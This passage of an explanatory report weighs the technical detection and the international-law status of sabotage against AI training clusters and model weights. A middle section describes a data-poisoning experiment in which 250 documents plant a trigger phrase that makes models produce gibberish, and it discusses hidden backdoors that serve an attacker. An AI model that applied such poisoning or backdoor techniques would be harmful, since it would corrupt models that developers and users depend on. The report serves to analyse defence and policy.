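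These results make the random checks described for fast16 look more promising. If errors affect three percent of steps, as they did on average in the experiment by Altenbernd and colleagues, a developer who repeats 100 random steps on clean machines has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. Errors rare enough to escape a few hundred such checks would probably do little harm, unless the attacker could make each one much more damaging than a random fault.

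### How operators find the cause

Meta uses three systems to find chips that compute wrongly. Fleetscanner tests machines while they are out of service for maintenance and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. Ripple runs much shorter tests alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days. Hardware Sentinel looks for suspicious patterns in the errors that ordinary programs report, without running any tests. Meta says Hardware Sentinel outperforms the testing methods by 41 percent.

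Tests for faulty hardware can miss faults that depend on particular data. Wan and colleagues found that Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only about 70 percent of silent corruption at ByteDance. Ma and colleagues added checksums to the arithmetic, but the checksums raised few or no alarms on all but one of their faulty machines. They concluded that repeating calculations may be the most reliable method.

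When other tests don't find the faulty machine, ByteDance repeats part of the training on small groups of machines, then regroups them and does so again. The faulty machine is the one that was in a failing group both times. This works because silent corruption at ByteDance typically involves a single machine. Malware that spreads as fast16 did might be on every machine, in which case every group would fail the test or produce the same wrong answer.

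Unlike a worn-out chip, an attacker could also choose when to strike and tamper with the monitoring, but could leave malicious code for investigators to find. Routine repairs may even remove such code before anyone notices it. When restarting does not help, ByteDance's software goes back to an earlier version of the training code, which fixed about nine percent of failures in its largest jobs. This would also have removed any malicious code hidden in the latest version.

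### Backdoors and the difference between sabotage and subversion

An attacker can also interfere with a model without breaking into the cluster, by tampering with its training data, much of which comes from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much bad data this takes in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed in documents designed to make the models produce gibberish whenever the input contained a certain phrase.

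The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training data. Frontier models may require a different number, since the model in Meta's log, with two trillion weights, was about 150 times larger than any in this experiment. In a related test, further training on clean data slowly weakened the attack's effect.

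A hidden response of this kind is a backdoor, not a general loss of ability. The poisoned models still wrote normal text when the phrase was absent, since nearly everything else they learned came from clean data. An attacker who uses a backdoor usually wants the developer to finish and release the model, because the backdoor is useless until people rely on it. The experiment does not show that 250 documents could make a model less intelligent or delay its release, though it is often cited as a sign of how easily outsiders can corrupt AI.

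Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish model sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from model subversion, which makes it serve the attacker, for example by writing insecure code for certain users. They consider sabotage "relatively straightforward to detect" because developers regularly test what their models can do.

That seems right for large losses. For instance, Tyagi and colleagues' reading tests showed harm that measurements of how well the models predicted text did not. Small losses are harder to detect, because a developer training its largest model so far does not know exactly how good the model should be. Even when tests clearly show a problem, engineers have to find the cause, which took days in some of Meta's cases.

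Banerjee and Aarne also think states are currently unlikely to sabotage AI models, because the United States and China are not in an urgent race to build human-level AI and weapons development does not yet depend on AI. They think this could change soon. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex suggest that some governments already see AI computing as a military target, though destroying a rival's computers in wartime is a very different decision from secretly spoiling its model in peacetime.

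### How much time a project could lose

Suppose an attacker starts corrupting a training run on day 30 and the developer finds out on day 50. The developer takes seven days to investigate, then resumes from the day-30 checkpoint, so the project loses 27 days. If the cluster has 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, computing costs $4.8 million a day, and the 20 days of corrupted training waste $96 million. Leaving the chips idle during the investigation would cost another $33.6 million, unless the developer had other work for them.

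The scenarios in the table differ in the day of discovery and the last checkpoint the developer can trust. In every scenario, the corruption starts on day 30 and the investigation takes seven days.

| Discovery | Last clean checkpoint | Days of training to repeat | Total delay | Computing to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 31 | Day 30 | 1 | 8 days | $4.8 million |
| Day 50 | Day 30 | 20 | 27 days | $96 million |
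| Day 50 | Day 20 | 30 | 37 days | $144 million |
| Day 50 | None | 50 | 57 days | $240 million |
| Day 90 | Day 30 | 60 | 67 days | $288 million |

Every day that the corruption goes unnoticed adds a day to the delay, so the attacker gains most by staying hidden. The developer can limit the damage by testing checkpoints often and keeping old ones where an intruder cannot reach them. Leading developers publish little about either practice, so it is hard to say which row is most realistic.

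Seven days is longer than most of the investigations in the logs, though a real attack could take months to investigate, as the one on the smaller Polish heating plant did. But if the developer had a second cluster it trusted, it could resume from the old checkpoint there during the investigation, which would cut the delay in the example from 27 days to about 20.

The example also assumes that the 20 bad days produced nothing of value, which is rarely true of silent corruption. Even in the harsh tests by Altenbernd and colleagues, the faults wasted only 30 to 40 percent of the training. At that rate, the developer would have lost six to eight days of training by day 50. If the model could still learn normally, removing the cause and continuing from day 50 would make more sense than repeating all 20 days. Including the week of investigation, the delay would then be about two weeks. An attack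 that made training only five percent less effective would have set the developer back by one day by the time anyone found it.

A developer might still go back to day 30 if it feared that the attacker had also planted a backdoor. Ordinary tests could show that the model was as capable as expected but could not rule out a hidden response to some unknown phrase. The developer's distrust might therefore cause a longer delay than any damage to the model.

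## When a cyber operation is a use of force or an armed attack

Lawyers classify a cyberattack on an AI project mainly by what it damages and whom it hurts. How long it delays the project has little direct bearing. Most governments would compare malware that wrecks a cluster's chips to an attack with explosives, but many would not call it a use of force if the malware only wasted a month of training.

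### What the Charter forbids

The ban on force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter applies only to states, but a state is also responsible for the acts of hackers who follow its instructions or are under its control. A state may use force on another's territory only with that state's consent, with the Security Council's authorisation, or in self-defence against an armed attack under Article 51.

The danger of a rival's AI project is not on that list. The UN Security Council could authorise sabotage of a project that broke an international limit, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto such a resolution. States that sign an AI treaty might consent to sabotage in advance, but a government caught breaking the treaty would probably try to withdraw its consent.

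Governments now largely agree that these articles apply to cyber operations. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that they cover "any use of force, regardless of the weapons employed". *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024) surveys what governments have said since. UN expert groups that included all five permanent members of the Security Council agreed in 2013, 2015 and 2021 that the Charter applies to cyber operations. Another round of talks failed in 2017, partly because some countries thought that applying Article 51 would militarise cyberspace, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024). None of the three agreements defines how much harm an operation must do to count as force.

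Threatening a cyberattack can also be unlawful. Britain holds that threatening a cyber operation can breach Article 2(4) if the operation's effects would be similar to those of physical force. Finland adds that the threat must be "sufficiently precise and directed against another State", according to the national statements in CCDCOE's *Use of force*. On that reading, a public threat to wreck the cooling at a named data center would probably be unlawful, while a general warning that states may interfere with dangerous AI projects might not be.

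### The "scale and effects" test

The usual test comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling on American support for rebels in Nicaragua. The court reserved the term "armed attack" for "the most grave forms of the use of force", and judged gravity by an operation's "scale and effects". It also held that a state uses force when it arms and trains guerrillas, even if its own forces do not fight.

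Rule 68 of Tallinn Manual 2.0 applies the ban in Article 2(4) to cyber operations. Under Rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as force. Under Rule 71, scale and effects also determine whether it is an armed attack, which requires graver harm.

Rule 69 defines a use of force, but the experts took its test from the court's discussion of armed attacks. Michael Schmitt and Pakkam found no state that objects to this. Schmitt directed the work on the manual, so he has a stake in showing that governments follow it, but the statements he and Pakkam quote support him on this point. Australia, Germany and the 55 members of the African Union all compare cyber operations with physical force, as the rule does.

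Comparing a cyber operation to a bombing works well when both could cause the same damage. American officials give the examples of causing a nuclear meltdown, opening a dam above a town and crashing aircraft. The comparison helps much less when sabotage of a training run makes a model slightly worse, because bombing has no equivalent effect.

### Eight factors for the unclear cases

For operations that do not directly injure people or destroy things, the manual suggests weighing several factors. The table shows the eight that Denmark lists in its national position and applies them to two kinds of AI sabotage.

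| Factor | What it asks | Cooling attack that ruins chips | Months of hidden degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad is the harm to people, property or national interests? | Physical damage, perhaps extensive | Lost time and money |
| Immediacy | How soon do the effects appear? | Within hours | After weeks or months |
| Directness | How closely do the effects follow from the act? | Closely | Loosely, since engineers' decisions also affect the result |
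| Invasiveness | How far did the operation get into a secure system? | Far | Far |
| Measurability | Can the victim count the harm? | Yes, in chips | Only roughly |
| Military character | Is there a link to armed forces? | Depends on the attacker and the cluster's use | The same |
| State involvement | How close is the state to the operation? | Very close if its own agency did it | The same, but harder to prove |
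| Presumptive legality | Does international law usually leave such acts alone, as it does spying? | No | Disputed, since tampering goes further than spying |

Severity is the only factor that can by itself make a cyber operation a use of force. The other factors are considered together, and the weight of each depends on the circumstances. A very invasive operation that causes only inconvenience would probably not be a use of force.

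The factors are a guide to how governments are likely to react, and no court or treaty requires anyone to use them. They grew out of an article Schmitt wrote in the late 1990s. The Netherlands finds them useful but says they are "not binding legal criteria", and Denmark admits that few states have publicly endorsed this particular list. Governments also choose among the factors and add others. France considers an operation's intended effects as well as its actual ones, and the United States considers the attacker's intent.

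Two governments could therefore apply the factors in good faith to the same operation and reach opposite answers. The US Defense Department warned in 2020 that even if its own lawyers conclude an operation is not a use of force, the targeted state "may disagree". This is a serious problem for a strategy that relies on sabotage looking milder than an airstrike, because the targeted state's view of the law will influence how it responds.

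### Stuxnet as a test case

The first Tallinn Manual says that acts that "destroy or damage objects" are unambiguously uses of force. Stuxnet broke centrifuges, and the manual's experts agreed unanimously that it was an act of force, Schmitt told The Washington Times (2013). The experts were divided on whether Stuxnet's effects were severe enough to make it an armed attack.

Iran's output of enriched uranium rose during the Stuxnet attack, and the attack may have barely delayed its nuclear program. This doesn't seem to undermine the experts' conclusion that Stuxnet was a use of force, since they based it on the damage to the centrifuges. The limited effect on the program might matter more to whether Stuxnet was an armed attack, which depends on the gravity of the harm.

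James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the newspaper that the experts were "writing way ahead of practice". He had a point, because scholars cannot make international law, and governments had said little about specific attacks, as is still the case. Brazil wrote in 2021 that, as far as is generally understood, no state had ever claimed that a cyberattack broke the ban on force. That includes Iran after Stuxnet. The experts' unanimous view is good evidence of what specialist lawyers would say about a cyberattack that wrecks machinery, but they were not speaking for governments.

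### What the armed-attack label allows

A state that suffers an armed attack may respond with force, and allies may help it. If the attack was a cyber operation, the state can lawfully respond with conventional weapons such as missiles. The response must be necessary, meaning that nothing short of force would stop the attack, and proportionate, meaning that it uses no more force than the defence requires. If the operation was a use of force but not an armed attack, most governments think the victim may respond only by means other than force, such as countermeasures.

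The United States treats the thresholds for a use of force and an armed attack as the same, so in its view any unlawful use of force can trigger the right of self-defence. Schmitt and Pakkam call this position an outlier, because no other state has publicly adopted it for cyber operations.

A rival that ruined chips in an American data center would thus face a government that already claims the right to respond with force. But if American hackers destroyed a rival's chips and the operation had no other legal basis, the same reasoning would give that rival a right to respond with force. To deny that right, American lawyers would have to argue that the operation was not a use of force.

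A victim must also be able to show who attacked it. CCDCOE's *Self-defence* quotes the Dutch view that a state may use force in self-defence only if the attack's origin and the identity of those responsible are "sufficiently certain". Governments took a median of eight months to blame Russia publicly for the operations on Britain's list, and a victim that waited that long would struggle to show that force was still necessary. Germany describes classifying an operation as an armed attack as "a political decision taken in the framework of international law", which suggests that a government's wider interests will influence the decision.

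An attacker does not necessarily avoid committing an armed attack by splitting the operation into small pieces. The Tallinn experts, France, Singapore and NATO all accept that related operations by the same attacker can add up to an armed attack. This would matter for a saboteur who ruined a few hundred chips every week.

A state that sabotaged AI infrastructure would find it hard to claim self-defence. Most states that accept self-defence before an attack require the attack to be imminent, and building an AI system is not obviously an armed attack.

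### Where governments disagree

Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 states that have published positions on how international law applies to cyber operations. That is about a fifth of the UN's members, though the African Union's common position covers its 55 members. The states in the table below have either specifically addressed harm short of physical damage or stressed physical harm. The quotations come from CCDCOE's two collections.

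| State | Can it be force without physical damage? | Can it be an armed attack without physical damage? |
|---|---|---|
| France | Yes, depending on "the actual or intended effects" and other circumstances | Yes, with considerable "economic damage" |
| Norway | It may be, for sabotage that severely disrupts power, telecoms or banks | It may be, if it "severely damages or disables" critical infrastructure |
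| Netherlands | It "cannot be ruled out" for very serious economic harm | "No international consensus" |
| Ireland | Yes, for "significant impairment of functionality of critical infrastructure" | "Conceivable", in exceptional circumstances |
| Singapore | Implied by its view of armed attacks | Yes, for a "sustained and long-term outage" of critical infrastructure |
| Italy | "Controversial" for mere loss of function | Yes, for "disruption in the functioning of critical infrastructure" |
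| Israel | Not yet, but "there may be room to further examine" the question | No separate answer |
| Finland | Only if the impacts are "similar to those of the use of force" | It generally requires "death, injury or substantial material damage", but whether economic collapse could count "merits further consideration" |
| United States | Its test stresses physical damage like that of a bomb or missile | The same test |
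| United Kingdom | Only if the effects resemble those of physical force | It stresses "death and destruction" |
| Iran | It stresses "material damage to property and/or persons" | It depends on the attack's "gravity" |

Some of these positions are hard to apply. Italy considers it controversial whether loss of function is a use of force, yet includes it among armed attacks, even though every armed attack is also a use of force. Schmitt and Pakkam count Iran among the states that treat loss of function as damage, but this reading is uncertain because the Iranian text refers to material damage and gravity without mentioning function. Iran says its protection for "vital national infrastructures" covers privately owned infrastructure, which would matter for AI because companies own most of the large clusters.

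The largest gap is in what is known of China's and Russia's positions. Both sat in the UN expert groups as permanent members of the Security Council, and both accepted there that the Charter applies to cyber operations. But neither appears among the national statements on the use of force that CCDCOE had collected by 2024, and Schmitt and Pakkam quote neither on where the threshold lies. China is usually the rival in American discussions of MAIM. A Chinese planner would know that Washington's test is mainly about physical damage, but an American planner could not look up whether Beijing would treat disabling a cluster as a use of force.

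The governments most open to including non-physical harm worry mainly about services the public depends on, such as electricity, banking and telecommunications. None of the positions in the table mentions AI training. A developer whose chips also run models for hospitals could argue that its cluster is critical infrastructure, and Estonia has said that growing reliance on digital services can "lower the threshold for harmful effects". The argument would be much weaker for a cluster that only trains models nobody uses yet.

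Economic harm alone is even less likely to make a cyber operation a use of force or an armed attack. The states that drafted the UN Charter rejected a proposal to extend the ban beyond armed force, and governments have generally not treated sanctions as force. Only France has said clearly that economic damage by itself can make a cyberattack an armed attack. The legal scholar Yoram Dinstein, quoted by Schmitt and Pakkam, doubts that purely financial losses would be enough, but thinks the case would be clearer if a country's whole economic infrastructure were close to collapse. NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage, yet according to Brazil, no government had called it a breach of the ban on force by 2021. Sabotage that spoiled a training run costing a few hundred million dollars is therefore unlikely to qualify on the basis of financial loss alone.

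A third edition of the Tallinn Manual may clarify some of this. CCDCOE began the project in 2021 and asked experts around the world to suggest revisions based on what states had said and done since 2017. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (June 2025) announced a contribution on settling disputes peacefully, presumably for the new edition. Just Security's *Marko Milanovic*, a profile of one of the general editors, calls the project "ongoing". As of early December 2026 the new edition does not appear to be out, so the 2017 text is still the latest.

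### A long blackout that breaks nothing

The closest worked example to an AI shutdown is CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, which is about a power grid. It is part of the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online collection of invented cases with legal analysis. The toolkit's backers include the US Naval War College, the International Committee of the Red Cross and China's Wuhan University, according to the University of Exeter's *Award-winning cyber law resource has 2025 update*.

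In the scenario, one state's intelligence service hides remote-control equipment in computers on their way to another state's electricity company. Later, tens of thousands of homes lose power. The control room's reports show normal operation, as they did at Natanz, so technicians have to travel to each site and restart the grid equipment by hand. Many homes have no electricity for days. The economy suffers somewhat, but nobody is hurt and nothing breaks. Investigators find the hidden equipment much later and trace it to the foreign service.

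According to the Toolkit, this is probably not a use of force under current law. It is even less likely to be an armed attack, according to the Toolkit, because nothing was destroyed, although some of the Tallinn experts would have counted severe disruption of critical infrastructure as an armed attack even without destruction.

One paragraph of the analysis says that deaths and destruction are reasonably foreseeable in such an operation, for instance in hospitals, but in the scenario only residential areas lose power. Foreseeable harm still matters, because Australia and New Zealand consider the consequences an attacker could reasonably expect as well as those that happen. If an attacker blacked out a city and nobody happened to die, the lack of deaths would not be a complete defence.

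The analysis also shows how secrecy can weaken the victim's right to use force. By the time the victim knew who was responsible, it had restored the power and the attack was over, so force could no longer be necessary to stop it. Some scholars would allow force to prevent further attacks under certain conditions, but the Toolkit describes this as a minority argument. The victim could still take the matter to the Security Council. The victim's own options would be the same as for other breaches of international law, so the lawyers think it may not need to decide whether the blackout was a use of force.

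An AI developer with an idle training cluster would have a weaker case than the electricity company, because the blackout cut off a service that people need every day, whereas most people would not notice a stopped training run.

### Four kinds of AI sabotage

Suppose malware stops a cluster's cooling pumps and the heat destroys several thousand chips. This would be a use of force under the experts' view of Stuxnet, and governments that require physical damage should agree with those that do not. A missile that ruined the same chips and hurt nobody would have much the same legal status, so malware brings little legal advantage if the damage is equal.

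Lawyers could still disagree about how much equipment has to break, since some think minor damage falls outside Article 2(4). They would probably also disagree about whether the operation was an armed attack, as they did over Stuxnet. A death at the site, or a fire that destroyed the building, would make it much easier to argue that it was. If the chips switched themselves off in time and the pumps worked again afterwards, there would be no physical damage, and the legal question would be the same as for any temporary shutdown.

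If an attacker locks out a cluster's operators or disables its software, and everything works again two weeks later, the operation is probably not an armed attack. Even France, which has one of the broadest positions, says that force with "limited or reversible" effects may fall short of one. Schmitt and Pakkam cite a test by the legal scholars Terry Gill and Kinga Tibori-Szabó that supports the same conclusion. It would treat an operation without immediate physical harm as an armed attack if a state could not perform essential functions for a prolonged period and could not easily reverse the effects.

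States could disagree about whether the shutdown is a use of force. On the stricter positions it is not, because nothing broke, but France, Ireland or Norway could call it force if the lost service was important enough. The answer therefore depends more on what the cluster was doing than on how long it was down. The case for calling it force would be weak if the cluster was only training a new model, but strong if it ran a country's missile defence, since Poland lists deactivating such a system as a possible use of force.

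If the developer has complete copies elsewhere, erasing its stored data has the weakest claim to be a use of force. The storage still works, and restoring the data takes some time and labour. Lawyers disagree about whether data is an object that can be damaged, but this matters less in practice while the copies survive.

The attacker's intent could affect the classification. An attacker who tried to erase every copy and missed one has done little harm, but France considers intended effects, and the United States also looks at intent. The classification could also change if the backups proved incomplete or if the malware left the storage devices permanently unusable. Every government in the table would recognise the broken hardware as damage, although a few ruined drives might be too minor to count.

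Most of the factors weigh against treating an operation that secretly degrades a model over several months as a use of force. The harm appears late, depends partly on the engineers' own choices and is hard to measure. Current positions give little support for calling such an operation a use of force and even less for calling it an armed attack. Adding up the effects would not strengthen the case much, because many small losses of training time still involve no physical damage. If the developer discovered the tampering only after the attacker had gone, it would also be hard to show that a forcible response was necessary.

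The main dispute is whether severe economic or strategic harm can make a cyber operation a use of force or an armed attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats the AI race as a matter of national survival, and a government that agreed might see the secret sabotage of a model as a grave attack on its security. States' published positions do not clearly support that view, except perhaps where the model had a military role. France says that penetrating military systems "to compromise French defence capabilities" could be a use of force, and does not mention physical damage.

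The answer could change if the developer released the degraded model and it then caused a fatal accident. The victim state would have to show that the attacker could reasonably have expected such an accident, and that it followed closely enough from the tampering. This would be easier to show for a model built to control aircraft than for a general chatbot that somebody later connected to an aircraft.

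## Whether corrupting data or model weights counts as damage

A saboteur could leave the chips intact and still erase or corrupt a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Lawyers have argued for more than a decade about whether harm to data alone counts as damage, but most of them were writing about wars already under way. The proposals for AI sabotage mainly concern peacetime, so only some of the lawyers' conclusions apply.

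### Attacks in war and force in peace

The UN Charter governs whether a state may use force against another. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how both sides fight once a war has started, whichever of them was to blame. Both use the word "attack", but in the Charter it means an act that entitles the victim to respond with force. In the law of armed conflict, the standard definition comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, which describes attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence".

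This definition matters in wartime because most of the rules that protect civilians apply only to attacks. Commanders may attack only military targets, must take practical precautions to reduce civilian harm, and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain they expect. An operation that falls short of an attack carries looser duties, mainly to take "constant care" to spare civilians.

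*International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026) illustrates the difference between physical damage and data loss with a hypothetical case. Malware hits the power grid that supplies two data centers, one running military simulations and the other storing social security records. Lawyers on all sides would call the operation an attack if the attacker expected the malware to start fires. If the attacker expected it only to delete data, lawyers who require physical harm would not call it an attack, and under their view wiping the social security records would break few rules.

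### From broken hardware to corrupted data

In *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), a post on the US Military Academy's law blog Articles of War, University of Queensland law professor Rain Liivoja sets out the range of views on what makes a cyber operation an attack. The table shows the four views that have public support. Most of the states listed come from Biggio and Kastelic, who divide them into only two camps, so their placement in the table is approximate.

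| What makes a cyber operation an attack | Tallinn Manual experts | States that come closest |
|---|---|---|
| Expected injury, death or physical damage | All agreed that this is enough | Israel, Denmark, Czech Republic, United Kingdom, Australia |
| Loss of function so serious that the owner must replace physical parts | A majority, who treated it as a kind of damage | Ukraine's defence ministry, perhaps New Zealand |
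| Disabling a system, even without physical damage | A minority | France, Austria, Ireland, Japan, Colombia, Slovenia |
| Corrupting or destroying data, even if the system still works | Linked to the view that data is an "object", which the majority rejected | Germany, Pakistan, Costa Rica |

Liivoja also lists a stricter view, that no cyber operation is an attack because code is not itself violent. Nobody seems to defend this view publicly, though some of the states that avoid the subject may hold it.

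Ukraine's position, which comes from a Green Paper that its defence ministry has been developing for internal use, seems almost identical to the Tallinn majority's. Inna Zavorotko, who heads the ministry's international law division, describes it in Articles of War's *Cyber Operations in the Multidomain Battlespace* (2026) as a middle way between the majority and a broader reading. But the majority had already accepted that a loss of function is damage if repairing it "requires replacement of physical components", a passage that Emily Bobenrieth quotes in Articles of War's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict for AI-Enabled Cyber* (2025).

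Zavorotko applies the standard to the December 2023 cyberattack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. About 24 million subscribers lost service for two days, and bank terminals and air-raid alert relays stopped working. Zavorotko thinks this can "plausibly" count as an attack but does not name any part that Kyivstar had to replace. If engineers could restore service by reinstalling software, the case would fail the ministry's test, unless the hackers could foresee that people would be hurt without air-raid warnings. Most software sabotage of a training cluster would be hard to count as an attack for the same reason.

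Biggio and Kastelic found 24 states that mention the notion of attack in their published positions. Twelve take a broad view, six a narrow one, and six have no clear view. These counts involve some interpretation. Biggio and Kastelic class New Zealand's view as narrow because it requires a loss of function "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack", which they take to mean a permanent loss. But Schmitt (2022), in *International Humanitarian Law and the Conduct of Cyber Hostilities*, classes it as broad.

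Schmitt expected states to abandon the narrow view as their societies grew more dependent on computers. The count of twelve to six fits that forecast, but most governments have not stated a position. Jeff Biller of the US Air Force Academy predicts in Articles of War's *The Law of Cyber Operations* (2026) that states will keep resisting clearer protection for civilian data, because vague rules leave them free to disrupt an enemy's civilian systems.

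### Whether data is an "object"

Additional Protocol I protects "civilian objects", so much of the dispute is about whether data can be an object. Most of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 experts concluded in the commentary on Rule 100 that it cannot, "at least in the current state of the law" (quoted in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Data as a Military Objective*). The usual reason is that "object" ordinarily means something people can see and touch. If deleting data foreseeably injures someone or breaks something, lawyers who hold this view judge the operation by that harm.

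Critics, including Mačák in *Military Objectives 2.0*, answered that data should count because people can alter and destroy it. Schmitt (2015) replied to Mačák and another critic, but his 2022 article gives their side its best example. If the law forbids an army to burn a civilian archive's paper records, it is hard to explain why the army may wipe the same records from a server. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) likewise warns of a gap in protection for essential civilian data, such as medical files, tax records and election lists.

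The broad view also has a drawback. Armies have long aimed propaganda at enemy civilians, and Schmitt points out that treating data as an object would largely forbid them to do so by cyber means. He now thinks both views have serious shortcomings. As a stopgap, he suggests that states promise to spare data that essential civilian services depend on, whatever they think the law requires.

Biggio and Kastelic count only 11 states that have addressed whether data is an object. Seven treat it as one, including France, Germany, Austria, Colombia and Costa Rica. Israel and Denmark do not, and two states are undecided. Ukraine's Green Paper covers the status of data, according to Zavorotko, who does not report what position it takes.

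France treats content data, such as records, as an object, but not process data, which makes systems work. At a workshop that Klaudia Klonowska describes in *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (Articles of War, 2026), some experts classed AI models as process data and training data as content data. If France agreed, its approach would protect a civilian developer's training data as an object but not the model weights. Schmitt finds the French distinction appealing but doubts that it has a legal basis. The distinction is also hard to apply to weights, because a running model is part of a working system, while a stored checkpoint is more like a record.

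Calling weights an object would not always protect them. If an army used a model to plan operations, its enemy could lawfully attack the weights in wartime, and might even have to erase them instead of bombing the building that houses them. An attacker who can choose between targets of similar military value must pick the one that endangers civilians least, which Biggio and Kastelic think may mean attacking only the data. Schmitt reaches much the same result without treating data as an object, because commanders must also choose the least harmful method that works equally well. However, they may save a cyber tool for a more valuable target if using it once would expose it. The law can therefore favour a cyberattack over an airstrike in wartime, but this reasoning assumes that the attacker may lawfully strike the target.

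### Erased and altered weights

No government appears to have said publicly how its view of data applies to model weights. The answers in the table are inferences from each government's general position on data.

| What happens to the weights | If an attack requires physical harm or new parts | If disabling a system is enough | If harm to data is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy erased, backups intact | No | Perhaps, if a service stops until the developer reloads the model | Yes on a literal reading, although the model survives |
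| Every copy erased | No, unless the loss foreseeably causes physical harm | Probably, if people were using the model; doubtful if it was unreleased | Yes |
| Weights altered so that the model works badly | Only if its mistakes foreseeably cause physical harm | Unclear, because the system still runs | Yes |

France comes closest to counting the loss of a single copy of a model. It counts temporary and reversible effects if the enemy has to act to restore the system, for example by reinstalling a network, so having to reload a model might be enough. But erasing a spare copy that nobody was running would not stop any system.

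The narrow views give a strange result when an attack destroys the last copy of a model. If that copy is on a hard drive, malware that permanently ruins the drive causes physical damage, while malware that wipes it does not, although the developer loses the model either way.

Lawyers who treat loss of function as damage would look for something that no longer works. After an attack that corrupts a model's weights, the cluster can still train models and the drives can still store them. If hospitals were using the model, their service has stopped, perhaps for months. But if the model was unreleased, it is hard to name a function that anyone has lost.

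France's test is whether equipment still provides "the service for which they were implemented". A model whose altered weights make its answers slightly worse arguably still does. Germany's definition covers this case more easily because it counts harmful effects on stored information.

On the narrow views, whether corrupting a model counts as damage depends on what the model controls. Israel accepts that a loss of function can be part of a chain leading to physical damage, for example when cutting the power to a military airfield is likely to make an aircraft crash. Corrupting a model that guides aircraft would fit the same pattern.

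It may also be unclear who carried out the attack. If an army's AI system strikes the wrong target because an opponent interfered with it, either side might bear an attacker's legal duties. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), Jonathan Kwik proposes to settle this by asking what harm the interfering side could foresee. Somebody who corrupted a general-purpose model early in training might not know whether it would be used to write essays or choose targets.

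### The file, the computing time and the model's uses

The developer's loss from a deleted model file can depend heavily on whether a backup survives. At the $4.8 million a day assumed earlier for a cluster of 100,000 chips, erasing the only copy of a model after 90 days of training would force the developer to repeat $432 million of computing. With a clean backup from the previous day, the developer would have to repeat only $4.8 million of it.

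A rule based on the file would treat both deletions alike. Basing the rule on computing time would reflect what the developer lost, but the rule would then be about economic harm, since the chips are intact and can do the work again.

Unlike the burnt records in the archive example, weights can also be replaced if the developer still has the code, training data and chips to train another model. The new weights would probably differ, but the model might work just as well. When retraining is possible, the case for protecting weights in the same way as irreplaceable records is weaker.

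Judging damage by what a model is used for fits existing law best, because its uses connect lost or altered weights to effects on people and machines. Most governments that have taken a position would therefore find it easier to call sabotaging a hospital's working model an attack than erasing a more expensive model still in training.

### Whether a high price makes weights property

Erasing model weights worth $432 million does not count as damage merely because they are valuable property. National law may well protect weights as property or as a trade secret and punish anyone who erases them, but debts, patents and shares are property too, and that does not make them objects under Additional Protocol I. Whether an operation is an attack does not depend on the price of what is lost either, since blowing up a cheap shed is an attack and causing a costly fall in share prices normally is not.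 The value of the weights could affect whether civilian harm was excessive, but only for lawyers who had already accepted that weights can suffer damage.

The argument from price is even weaker under the Charter, because most governments do not treat economic loss alone as force. In 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, almost 700 times the loss in the example, and most lawyers did not consider this a use of force. The comparison is imperfect because those governments blocked assets within their own reach, whereas a saboteur would enter computers in another country and destroy something there. That intrusion may be unlawful for other reasons, but it does not make the financial loss a use of force.

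In *Attacking Big Data*, published in Articles of War, Gary Corn and Eric Jensen think that poisoning a rival's training data is unlikely to be a use of force. They think most other cyber operations, including some that disrupt their targets, are also unlikely to qualify.

The property argument is more convincing when it doesn't rely on price. Owners usually care far more about what is on a drive than about the drive, so a rule that protects only the hardware misses most of the harm. That is a good reason to change the law, and several states have moved in that direction for wartime, but it does not show that the UN Charter's ban on force already covers erasing model weights.

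### How far the wartime answers apply in peacetime

American doctrine uses nearly the same test for whether a cyber operation is a use of force and whether it is an attack. As Bobenrieth explains, the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual calls a wartime cyber operation an attack if causing the same effects by physical means would count as a use of force. An American military lawyer who decided that erasing model weights was not a use of force would therefore probably also decide that it was not an attack.

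Other governments may not give the same answer to both questions. A broad definition of attack in wartime protects more civilians, while a broad definition of armed attack gives states more grounds for going to war, so a government can want one without the other. Germany holds that harming stored information can be an attack in war, but that is weak evidence that it would call deleting a rival's model weights a use of force in peacetime.

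Conclusions about physical damage carry over better, since burnt-out chips count as damage under every view in the first table and meet most governments' tests for force. An operation that burns out chips might even start an armed conflict between the two states, which would bring the wartime rules into effect. But according to Biller, states made no real progress in 2025 on the question of when a cyber operation starts an armed conflict.

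Slow sabotage also raises a problem of timing. Samuel White of the National University of Singapore points out in *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (Articles of War, 2026) that states poison data mainly in peacetime, before the law of armed conflict applies. If war later breaks out and the corrupted model misdirects ambulances, the wartime rules do not apply retroactively to the original tampering. White wants to narrow this gap with the Martens Clause, an old treaty provision that invokes basic principles of humanity where no specific rule applies. On the orthodox view, however, that clause is also part of the law of armed conflict, so lawyers would have to judge the tampering under the UN Charter and the other peacetime rules on interference between states.

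## The law on sabotage below the threshold of force

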